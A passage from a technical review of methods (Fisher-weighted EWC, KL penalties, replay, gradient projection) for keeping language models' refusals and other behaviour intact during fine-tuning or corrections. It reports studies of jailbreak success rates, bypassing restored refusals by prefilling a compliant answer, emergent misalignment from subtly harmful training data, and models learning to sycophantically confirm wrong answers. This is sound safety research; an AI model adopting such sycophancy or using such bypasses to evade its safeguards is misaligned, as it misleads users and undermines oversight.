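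Adding examples of the useful behaviour to the correction data has had mixed results. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure made it much less open to evidence on one fact-checking dataset. When Ma and colleagues instead trained it on examples of both behaviours, it gave way to pressure 26.4 points less often than the original model and accepted evidence slightly more often. Across four models and four datasets, however, joint training improved both behaviours in only nine of 16 cases.

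*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its reward, with separate terms for resisting pressure and using evidence. The training reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though the training data did not include that form of pressure. Neither study compared its method with EWC.

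## Does it preserve safety behaviour in large language models?

In most experiments on Fisher penalties and safety, researchers start with a language model that refuses harmful requests, train it on something harmless such as school mathematics, and check whether it still refuses. This is the reverse of a correction, where training should change the unsafe behaviour and preserve the ordinary behaviour.

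Some lessons apply both to protecting safety behaviour during other training and to protecting other behaviour during a correction. In both cases, the penalty has to hold one behaviour in place while the weights adapt to something else, and a badly chosen $\lambda$ or a poor Fisher estimate does the same harm. The cases differ in how much the two goals conflict. Solving mathematics problems doesn't require a model to answer harmful requests, so weights that do well at both mathematics and refusal probably exist nearby. Correction data are often less distinct from the protected data. The experiments are most relevant to correcting a model that refuses too much, but that correction directly targets refusals, which mathematics training does not.

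Robotics provides a rare example of using EWC while correcting unsafe behaviour. *Act on What You See* (2026) describes a navigation model that first learns to move considerately around people, then learns to slow down or stop when a collision is coming. In the second stage, an EWC penalty protects what the model learned in the first. The Fisher values come only from camera frames of safe situations, which excludes the risky frames where the robot has to behave differently.

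### Keeping refusals through harmless training

The most direct test of EWC on refusals is in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which used LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023. The researchers first trained the model on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then trained it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing code. Afterwards they sent it harmful requests from three test sets, and an automated judge counted the unsafe answers.

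| Training method | Maths: unsafe answers | Maths: solved | Reviews: unsafe answers | Reviews: correct | Code: unsafe answers | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Distillation (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
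| Replay of stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

After mathematics training, EWC reduced unsafe answers by only about a third, while the other three methods nearly eliminated them. After code training, EWC gave much better protection, but the model learned far less. It solved 14 of 164 programming problems with EWC and 34 with plain fine-tuning, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The differences in mathematics scores are less certain, because each score comes from a 500-problem test and has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

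The three competing methods use different information. LwF penalises changes in the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers it uses to compute next-token probabilities. It measures these changes on the new task's examples, so it needs no safety data during fine-tuning. DER keeps a few hundred safety examples with the original model's output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. A-GEM also keeps safety examples but uses only their gradient. When a training step would increase the loss on these examples, A-GEM removes the part of the step that conflicts with that gradient.

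A-GEM is the projection method that protects a single direction and recomputes it as the weights move. Its success shows that a constraint on weight changes can preserve refusals through harmless training. EWC's poor result must therefore come from something more specific than constraining weight changes, such as its fixed matrix, its diagonal approximation or its settings.

One set of LwF's figures may be a copying error. In a second experiment, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the new task's data with harmful examples, and LwF's reported rates of unsafe answers on all three tasks were identical to those with harmless data, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A separate table gives 2.8% for mathematics with harmless data, which suggests that the 2.7% figure is at least close. When the harmful share rose to a fifth, LwF's rate jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

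Replay made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, a side effect that matters for corrections. In the experiment with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts after mathematics training, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues had dropped EWC by this stage, so they report no comparable figure for it.

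### Was the penalty badly set?

EWC's penalty appears to have been too weak on mathematics, where it lowered accuracy by only one point but did not prevent most of the damage to safety, and too strong on code, where it blocked much of the learning. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for all tasks. They report no value for $\lambda$, no search for one, and no method for estimating the Fisher matrix.

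A larger $\lambda$ might have changed the mathematics result considerably. EWC was more accurate than LwF there, so a stronger penalty could have protected more refusals before EWC's accuracy fell to LwF's level. The choice of $\lambda$ explains the code result less well, because EWC was worse than DER on both measures and changing $\lambda$ normally improves one at the expense of the other. Lowering it would have let the model learn more code but answer more harmful requests.

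A faulty Fisher matrix could explain both results. After training on thousands of refusals, the model was probably very confident about refusing, so the Fisher values for refusals would have been close to zero, and even smaller if the researchers used recorded answers to compute them. The penalty would then have mostly protected weights that matter for less certain answers, and hurt performance on the new task.

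A test on another language model shows how much the range of $\lambda$ matters. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all the weights of Gemma2-2B on Lithuanian web text. They wanted to preserve the model's knowledge rather than its refusals, so they computed the Fisher diagonal from MMLU questions. They trained the model without a penalty and with five values of $\lambda$ from 100 to a trillion.

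The model's average benchmark score dropped sharply without EWC. With EWC, English performance held up better on all seven benchmarks, and Lithuanian performance improved on five. The model kept its mathematical ability only at penalty strengths above a million. At a trillion, the model behaved almost like the original and had learned little. A developer who tried only strengths below a million could reasonably have concluded that EWC doesn't protect mathematical ability.

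Šliogeris and colleagues protected the model using one set of academic questions, and it also kept abilities measured by other tests, including reading comprehension and school mathematics. This is encouraging for corrections, but they didn't compare EWC with other methods or test safety. Knowledge may also be easier to protect than refusals, because it draws on many kinds of question, while a refusal can depend on a few opening words.

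### Applying the penalty to a low-rank adapter

Alssum and colleagues trained with LoRA, and their formula doesn't specify which weights the penalty applied to. This detail can make a difference. In LoRA, the change to each fixed weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin trainable matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + AB .$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The obvious way to add EWC is to compute a Fisher value for each entry of $A$ and $B$ and penalise changes to each entry separately. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, prove that this penalty generally differs from EWC on the full weights, because it omits the interaction between the two matrices.

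The problem appears in the smallest possible adapter, a single weight $W_0 + ab$ with a Fisher value of 1. By the chain rule, the Fisher value of $a$ is $b^2$ and that of $b$ is $a^2$. LoRA training usually starts with one factor at zero, so take $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Then $b$ has a Fisher value of zero and can change without penalty. If training moves the factors to $a = 0.1$ and $b = 3$, the weight changes by 0.3, and the quadratic formula gives a penalty of 0.045 nats. Penalizing $a$ and $b$ separately gives 0.005, a ninth of that.

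Separate penalties can also be too high. Suppose both factors start at 1, and training moves $a$ to 2 and $b$ to 0.5. Their product is still 1, so the network behaves exactly as before, but the separate penalties add up to 0.625 nats.

Zheng and colleagues therefore penalise the product:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\big[(AB)_{ij}\big]^2 .$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the Fisher value of entry $(i,j)$ in the full weight matrix. Only $A$ and $B$ are trained, but the penalty depends on their product $AB$. The penalty starts at zero because $AB$ does. If a developer continues training an existing adapter with product $A_0B_0$, the penalty must apply to the difference $AB - A_0B_0$.

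They compared the options on an image model that learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten stages. "Old skills kept" is one minus the average relative drop from each stage's best accuracy. "New learning" compares each stage's accuracy with that of a model trained on that stage alone.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Old skills kept | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% |
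| Separate, on $A$ and $B$ | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| On the product $AB$ | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Both penalties preserved old skills about equally well. The product penalty's advantage was in new learning, which suggests that separate penalties mainly hinder harmless changes. In this test, the second error in the example above mattered more. The product penalty needed about 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 18 for plain LoRA, and training took only slightly longer.

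They also tested a fixed Fisher matrix computed on the pretrained model, before it had learned any of the tasks. It hardly helped, with a final accuracy of 83.9%. They attribute this to noise from the frozen weights, but that conflicts with their argument that gradients for the full weights and for the adapter's product are identical. A simpler explanation is that a matrix computed before the model learns a task can't show which weights the learned skill depends on. Correcting an unsafe heuristic doesn't have this problem, because the model already has the protected behaviour when the developer computes the matrix.

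In their language-model experiments, LLaMA-3.2-1B learned five text-classification tasks in three different orders and averaged 63.1% accuracy with the product penalty, against 60.3% with the best other adapter method. They did not test refusals. Their image experiments also confirm that the best value of $\lambda$ depends on how the Fisher is estimated. It was 10 million with recorded labels and 100,000 with the exact formula on 500 examples. The exact version did slightly better, at 88.3%.

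### Which directions carry the refusals?

Some safety methods use the word "Fisher" for weightings that do not measure how sensitive the protected outputs are. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, split each LoRA update into an "alignment-critical" part and a task part. They penalise the first part by its Fisher-weighted size, add a second penalty on the task part, and discourage overlap between the two. But they compute the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task:

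$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_{\text{task}}\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}^\top\big].$$

The largest eigenvalues of this matrix correspond to directions in which the new task's loss is sensitive. Penalising movement along these directions slows learning of the task, and it protects refusals only if they are also the directions that matter for refusing. Das and colleagues offer some support for that overlap, reporting that even small movements along the most sensitive directions reduced refusal accuracy. A Fisher matrix computed from refusals would have measured the connection directly.

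The headline result is a reduction of up to 50% in the loss of safety behaviour compared with plain LoRA and full fine-tuning, neither of which is designed to preserve existing behaviour. The main text shows refusal rates in a heatmap, but it reports how each component affects accuracy on the new tasks, not refusals. The result is weak evidence that Fisher weighting preserves safety, because a penalty applied equally to all weights, or less training, might have done as well.

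In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a 2026 symposium paper, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues study safety classifiers, which screen requests before they reach another model. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Their method finds up to 32 directions along which a layer's activations vary most or separate harmful from harmless prompts, and penalises movement along them. It weights each direction by the average squared activation along it. They call this weight a diagonal approximation to the Fisher information, but it includes no gradient, so it can be large for a direction that has little effect on the output.

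Granite Guardian, one of the classifiers, refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning, none after ordinary fine-tuning, and 75% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The test used only 20 prompts, so each one changes the rate by 5 percentage points. It also identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, which works poorly for some classifiers. The original LlamaGuard refused only 5% of the prompts and gave neither a refusal nor a harmful answer to 90%.

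A larger test on WildGuard is more convincing. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the original model, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. Penalising the movement of these activations seems to help, but Hossain and colleagues show no results for an unweighted version, so it is unknown how much the weighting contributes. They rule out EWC as incompatible with LoRA's frozen weights, but Zheng and colleagues' product penalty contradicts this.

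There is better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, score weights by the size of their gradients on refusal examples and freeze the highest-scoring ones. Freezing acts like an infinitely strong penalty on some weights and none on the rest. Their main innovation is to rotate each weight matrix first. The new axes are the eigenvectors of

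$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big],$$

where $a$ is the layer's input on safety examples. This is the input factor of K-FAC, so the method selects weights in half of K-FAC's coordinate system.

In one experiment, researchers trained a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a harmless task and then sent it harmful requests, some of them disguised to get around refusals. With no weights frozen, 53.8% of the requests succeeded. Freezing a tenth of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4%. After the coordinates were rotated, freezing only a tenth reduced it to 14.7%. If safety behaviour depends on combinations of weights, a diagonal penalty in the original coordinates has the same difficulty protecting it as freezing individual weights does.

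A second comparison shows a much smaller benefit. On the chat version of the model, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates and 6.9% with important weights frozen in the rotated coordinates. Accuracy on school mathematics was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively, so the safer models learned slightly less. Freezing only 1% of the rotated weights protected refusals about as well as freezing 10%. Neither comparison included EWC or K-FAC with a penalty. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraints on weights alone are insufficient in any coordinates, and combines them with constraints on activations.

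### Restoring safety to a fine-tuned model

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, come closest to a correction. They start with a chatbot that has lost some of its refusals during fine-tuning. They then try to restore them without losing what the fine-tuning taught. The harmful answers serve as correction data, and examples from the new task serve as protected data. They state the aim as

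$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, so raising it makes them less likely. The step is

$$\delta \propto H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}} ,$$

with $H$ as the curvature of the task loss. This has the same form as the Fisher-weighted step $-F^{-1}g$, because the correction loss is minus $L_{\text{harm}}$.

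The method estimates the inverse of $H$ with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that infers curvature from how the gradient changes between nearby points. Unlike a diagonal approximation, L-BFGS captures interactions between weights. But the method stores only ten pairs of weight changes and gradient changes, for an adapter with about 17 million weights in Llama-2 7B. Some of these pairs come from harmful examples, so the matrix doesn't describe the protected task alone. The method takes three steps and recomputes the curvature before each one.

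They fine-tuned three chatbots with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 382 harmful requests.

| Measure | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: original model | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers: fine-tuned | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| Harmful answers: restored | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Loss on Dolly: original model | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
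| Loss on Dolly: fine-tuned | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Loss on Dolly: restored | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| School mathematics: fine-tuned | 72.4 | 60.2 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics: restored | 76.5 | 75.1 | 22.1 |

The method removed most or all of the harmful answers and kept most of the improvement on Dolly. The best competing method, which constrains the original fine-tuning, left harmful-answer rates of 8.1%, 3.4% and zero. The method worked less well when all the weights had been fine-tuned, reducing harmful answers from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2.

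The damage budget, $\varepsilon$, was not a firm limit. Bach and colleagues give its default as 0.1, but the loss on Dolly test examples rose by more than that for Qwen and Llama-2, even allowing for rounding. Their formula for the step drops the explicit limit and relies on keeping the step short. The default is also unclear, because their table of settings shows the main Llama-3.1 result of 3.0% harmful answers at 0.2, and 5.5% at 0.1.

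How much the curvature contributed is also uncertain. Simple gradient ascent on the harmful answers hardly improved safety, with 24.5% of answers still harmful, and reduced a science score to 30.5. The curvature method did much better, with 3.0% of answers harmful and a science score of 53.3. However, the utility scores in that row of the table are identical to those from the full fine-tuning experiment, so the table may mix results from different models.

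The two methods also differ in more than curvature, because the restoration method shrinks the adapter's weights slightly towards zero at each step. An adapter of zero would give back the original model, which was already safe, so part of the restoration may come from undoing some of the fine-tuning. Two results fit this explanation. Qwen's mathematics score returned almost to its original 76.4, and over the three steps the correlation between its losses on individual Dolly examples and the original model's rose from 0.01 to 0.46. Multiplying the whole adapter by a number below one would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

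This matters when a model learned the heuristic in its original training, because there is no earlier safe version to move back towards. Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning suppresses safety behaviour without erasing it. They found correlations of 0.85 to 0.995 between the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. These correlations show that the harmful texts the model rated as relatively likely before fine-tuning mostly remained so afterwards, which is weaker evidence about whether the mechanism for refusing is intact.

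The restored refusals were also easier to bypass than the original ones. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1 gave a harmful completion 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the original. They did not measure how often the restored models refused harmless requests, the most likely side effect of training against harmful answers. They expect the method to struggle when two goals depend heavily on the same weights, as sycophancy and trust in reliable sources partly do.

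## Is it better to constrain outputs or to replay old examples?

A Fisher-weighted penalty estimates how far a model's outputs have moved on the protected data. A developer who still has those data can measure the movement instead, by running the old and new models on the same prompts and comparing their probabilities. Adding the result to the training loss gives a KL penalty:

$$L(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

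Here $x$ runs over the protected prompts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Near the original weights, the gradient of the KL term is $F\delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix, but nobody has to compute or store $F$. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expansion to show that a KL penalty, read as a Bayesian prior, becomes a Gaussian for small weight changes. For such changes, EWC is in effect a KL penalty that ignores interactions between weights.

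The KL penalty is more accurate for larger steps, because the Fisher formula can underestimate changes to very confident answers or to weights that matter only in combination. The KL penalty also can't go out of date, because it uses the current model at every step.

The penalty is still an average, so a large change on a rare kind of prompt may barely raise it. It also covers only the prompts the developer thought to include, and each training step uses just a few of them.

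### What each method costs

Riemer and colleagues count a forward pass and a backward pass as equal amounts of compute, so ordinary training takes two passes per example. A KL penalty on the training examples adds one pass through the original model, which raises training compute to 1.5 times the ordinary amount. If the penalty uses separate protected examples, each takes three passes, so one protected example for every four training examples adds about 38% more compute. Under LoRA, the penalty needs no second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off restores the original. Replay takes slightly less compute, at two passes per old example.

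The Fisher method does nearly all of its extra computation at the start. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* estimates its Fisher diagonal once, from 100 batches of text, whereas its replay runs replace 10–30% of the fine-tuning tokens with old text. After that, a diagonal penalty adds very little computation to each step, but storing the diagonal takes about 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

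How much compute this saves depends on how often the developer reuses the Fisher matrix. With 1,000 protected prompts, computing the matrix's diagonal takes about 2,000 passes, plus those needed to generate the answers. A 200-step correction with a KL penalty on eight protected prompts per step takes 4,800 passes. The difference hardly matters for one correction, but a hundred corrections would take 480,000 passes with the KL penalty, while the diagonal would still take only 2,000. *CrispEdit* saves compute in the same way for its factual edits. The saving shrinks if the weights move so far that the matrix must be recomputed.

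The other reason to use the Fisher matrix is that the developer may not be able to keep the old data. A company that has to delete its users' conversations could compute the matrix first. Outsiders who correct an open model usually never had its training data, so they can neither replay it nor compute the matrix from it.

### Replaying the model's own text

If the old training data is missing, the original model can generate examples to replay instead. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* that replay is then nearly equivalent to the KL penalty. The average training loss on the generated examples equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so both methods push the weights in the same direction on average.

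Replaying old examples gives a noisier gradient than constraining outputs with a KL penalty. Suppose the fact-checker gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9. Before training begins, the KL penalty's gradient is zero, as it should be. Replay samples one answer at a time, so nine times in ten it pushes the weight up with a gradient of size 0.1, and otherwise it pushes the weight down with a gradient of size 0.9. These pushes cancel over many examples but not within a small batch.

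The two methods differ more when the old examples come from a source other than the model itself. If 80% of the recorded labels are "refuted" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, replay pulls the probability towards 0.8, while the KL penalty holds it at 0.9. This change from replay could make the model better or worse.

Marek and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's training data are not public, so they tried another model's training text and text that Llama wrote when given only a marker for the start of a document. A KL penalty on either kind of text almost completely prevented the loss of general knowledge. Ordinary replay of the other model's training text made the loss worse than fine-tuning with no protection.

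Riemer and colleagues got better results using ordinary web pages as replay data. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using LoRA on 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines. They computed the KL term on the new task's examples.

| Training | Points lost on general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.4 | 2.5 |
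| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

These are averages over the models and five tasks, with one web passage replayed per training example. Replay plus a weak KL penalty looks like the best tradeoff, with as much learning as plain fine-tuning and less than a fifth of the damage. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the models had written themselves, but couldn't make it varied enough to help much.

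Missing data is a weaker argument for EWC than it was when the method appeared, but it still applies in some cases. Text that a model generates from only a start token looks like web pages and textbooks, and will contain few conversations in which a user corrects the model or asks for something dangerous. To protect the model's behaviour in those conversations, a developer needs suitable prompts. The Fisher matrix keeps its advantage where real prompts have to be deleted and invented ones are a poor substitute.

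Replay doesn't help a model that lacks the capacity for both behaviours. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on English and Spanish text until it could learn no more, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. A strong KL penalty preserved its English but stopped it from reaching the target for Spanish. Most of their models were very small, so it is unclear how often a large chatbot comes near this limit.

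### A small set of protected examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested how well a developer can protect a model's general conduct with only a few examples of it. They compared seven methods:

- mixing the protected examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight
- a KL penalty on the protected examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on those examples
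- gradient projection, with the protected examples' gradient as the blocked direction
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer
- Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter's changes onto a subspace derived from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training
- O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for the protected data and the new task at right angles to each other

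In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice. They wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions but behave well everywhere else, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is acceptable only in one setting. The protected set contained about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers.

Mixing the 300 safety examples into the training data didn't help and made the model's general conduct slightly worse. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and the result varied little between runs. The gap probably exists largely because the protected answers did not come from Qwen. Mixing them in taught the model to imitate answers from another source, while the KL penalty used the same prompts to keep the model close to its own answers. A more varied set of safety examples worked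 better when mixed in, so the poor result is partly due to the particular 300 used here.

The other experiment produced sycophancy by accident, as ordinary training might. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model, with 2 billion weights, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. Gemma got better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to problems it could have solved if asked directly. The habit spread to other mathematics problems and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medicine.

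Here, the protected examples showed the assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection performed best, and the KL penalty and the activation penalty were also promising, but the differences are uncertain because the results varied widely over six runs. Gradient projection's result is consistent with Alssum and colleagues' tests, where A-GEM, a closely related method, did well. Both methods need the protected data throughout training.

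O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their graphs. This is weak evidence about EWC, because O-LoRA keeps two sets of weight changes orthogonal in the Euclidean sense without accounting for how sensitive the outputs are to each direction.

Protection mostly reached topics close to the protected examples. To stop Gemma from confirming wrong divisors, the protected set had to include examples about divisors. Azarbal and colleagues examined this more closely with an artificial rule, teaching Gemma to name a colour for each combination of a position and a trigger word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added examples with a single word from another category, such as food, Gemma relearned that word and little else. With five words, the recovery spread to other categories.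 Words for negative emotions, the category most like the changed one, were the hardest to protect.

That is a problem for corrections because the behaviour most at risk is usually the one most like the behaviour being corrected. A developer who trains a model to resist false claims can't rely on examples about cooking or geography to preserve its willingness to accept true ones.

### A penalty on the training data itself

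Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked at the problem from the side of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and compared five defences. Besides a KL penalty, these were:

- a penalty on changes in internal features
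- "persona vector" steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that the weights don't have to learn it
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant
- replay of harmless conversations, amounting to 5% of the training data

They also tried selecting which examples to replay. For each candidate, they compared the loss under the original model with the loss under models that had already become misaligned on other subjects, and kept the examples with the largest relative gap. They then discarded refusals, which had been making the answers less coherent. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

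| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Replay, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
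| Replay, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The middle column measures how well the model learned what the customer's data taught, so higher is better in this experiment. Selected replay did best overall, because it prevented nearly all of the broad misalignment without slowing the learning. The KL penalty was almost as protective but blocked nearly half of the learning. On a larger model with 32 billion weights, the KL penalty was more protective, with 2.8% misaligned answers against 4.5% for selected replay, but it blocked more than half of the learning. Every figure comes from a single run.

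The KL penalty interfered with learning most on an arithmetic task with swapped symbols, where, for instance, a plus sign means "multiply". The model solved 30–38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0–1% with the KL penalty, the same as with no training. Yet on questions in Faroese, a language the untrained model couldn't handle, the penalty slightly improved the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. The difficulty with the swapped symbols seems to be that they contradict something the model already does with great confidence, not just that they are new. Most corrections also contradict confident behavior.

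This result depends on where the penalty applies. Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL term on the training examples themselves, while Azarbal and colleagues used separate protected examples. Suppose the original model gives the wanted answer a probability of $p$. If the training loss and the KL penalty act on the same prompt, then the probability $q$ that minimises their sum is

$$q = \frac{1 + \beta p}{1 + \beta}.$$

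With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the wanted answer can't exceed 0.55, however long training lasts. If each token in a ten-token answer were held to 0.55, the model would produce the whole answer about once in 400 attempts. The penalty pushes the model to keep the answer that the correction is meant to remove. A penalty on separate prompts has no such ceiling, and it resists the correction only to the extent that the two behaviours share weights.

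Lowering the penalty's strength didn't avoid this. On the medical data, a $\beta$ of 0.03 let the model learn fully but left 10.3% of its general answers misaligned. At 0.1, misaligned general answers fell to 1.6%, and harmful answers in the trained field fell from 52.5% to 35.8%. At 0.3, both were close to zero. Riemer and colleagues also applied their penalty to the training examples and got good results, but their task was writing headlines, which doesn't conflict with anything a chatbot already does.

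A penalty on the training data is convenient because it needs no protected examples. It works because a model that changes less on the new task tends to change less elsewhere, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. When correcting a model, though, protected examples are worth the effort of collecting. Kaczér and colleagues' ranking of replay above the KL penalty isn't a like-for-like comparison, since replay had extra data and the penalty had none. When Azarbal and colleagues gave both methods the same examples, the KL penalty did better.

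### Weighting the tokens that matter

An ordinary KL penalty treats every token alike, though a refusal can depend on its first few words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) concentrate the penalty on 50 "safety tokens", such as "I", "cannot" and "but". These are the tokens whose probability in responses to harmful requests rises most between a base model and its safety-trained version. Raising their scores in a base model cut the rate of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had no such effect.

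They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on news classification, with a tenth of the data replaced by harmful examples, and added the parts of their method one at a time.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Successful attacks (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With more weight on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
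| With a corrected reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With less correction later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Choosing the tokens helped only slightly on this test, and the large gain came from correcting the reference. Wang and colleagues' penalty also uses the training data, which include harmful requests followed by harmful answers. Halfway through such an answer, even the original model predicts more harmful text, so copying its predictions protects very little. The researchers therefore mix in the predictions it makes without the request. Using separate protected examples that contain the original model's own refusals would avoid much of this problem.

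Their penalty also does more than preserve the old behaviour. The extra weights apply only to the reference, so even the original model would have a nonzero penalty, and training pushes towards the most heavily weighted tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, no HarmBench attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned model, compared with 9.5% against the original. Task accuracy and attack rates wouldn't show whether it had also begun to refuse harmless requests. The idea looks harder to apply to sycophancy, because opening with "yes, you're right" is correct in some conversations and sycophantic in others.

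*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* combines a fixed constraint on weights with a measured one on activations. The weight constraint resembles AlphaEdit's, with harmful prompts as the protected data. For the activation constraint, the method runs harmful prompts through the model at every step and penalises changes in features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

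The argument for needing both is that a layer's output can change because its weights change or because its inputs do. This is true of a single layer, but on a fixed text the inputs can change only if the weights in earlier layers have changed. The argument therefore applies to methods that constrain some layers and leave others free, not to weight constraints in general. With the combination, harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, averaged over three tasks, fell from 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning to 10.8%, compared with 18.9% for the best rival, with no loss of task accuracy. Each half alone also beat most of the rivals, but the comparison did not include a plain KL penalty. Training the autoencoder took about 100 million tokens of text, which is a lot for one correction.

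### How would EWC have done?

Neither Azarbal and colleagues nor Kaczér and colleagues tested a Fisher-weighted penalty, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. There are few direct comparisons. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, EWC protected refusals less well than replaying stored outputs, but they did not report tuning EWC's penalty strength.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) does choose EWC's strength on validation data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned a series of tasks, and on a scale where plain fine-tuning scored 0.92 for retaining them, EWC scored 0.973. A method that stores old data and penalises changes in selected internal features did about as well, at roughly 0.98. The difference was in new learning, where EWC had the lowest score of all the methods, while the method with stored data learned at least as much as plain fine-tuning. EWC's overall score was only 0.008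 higher than with no protection. (O-LoRA, which failed in Azarbal and colleagues' tests, was among the best here, so rankings from one setting don't carry over reliably to another.)

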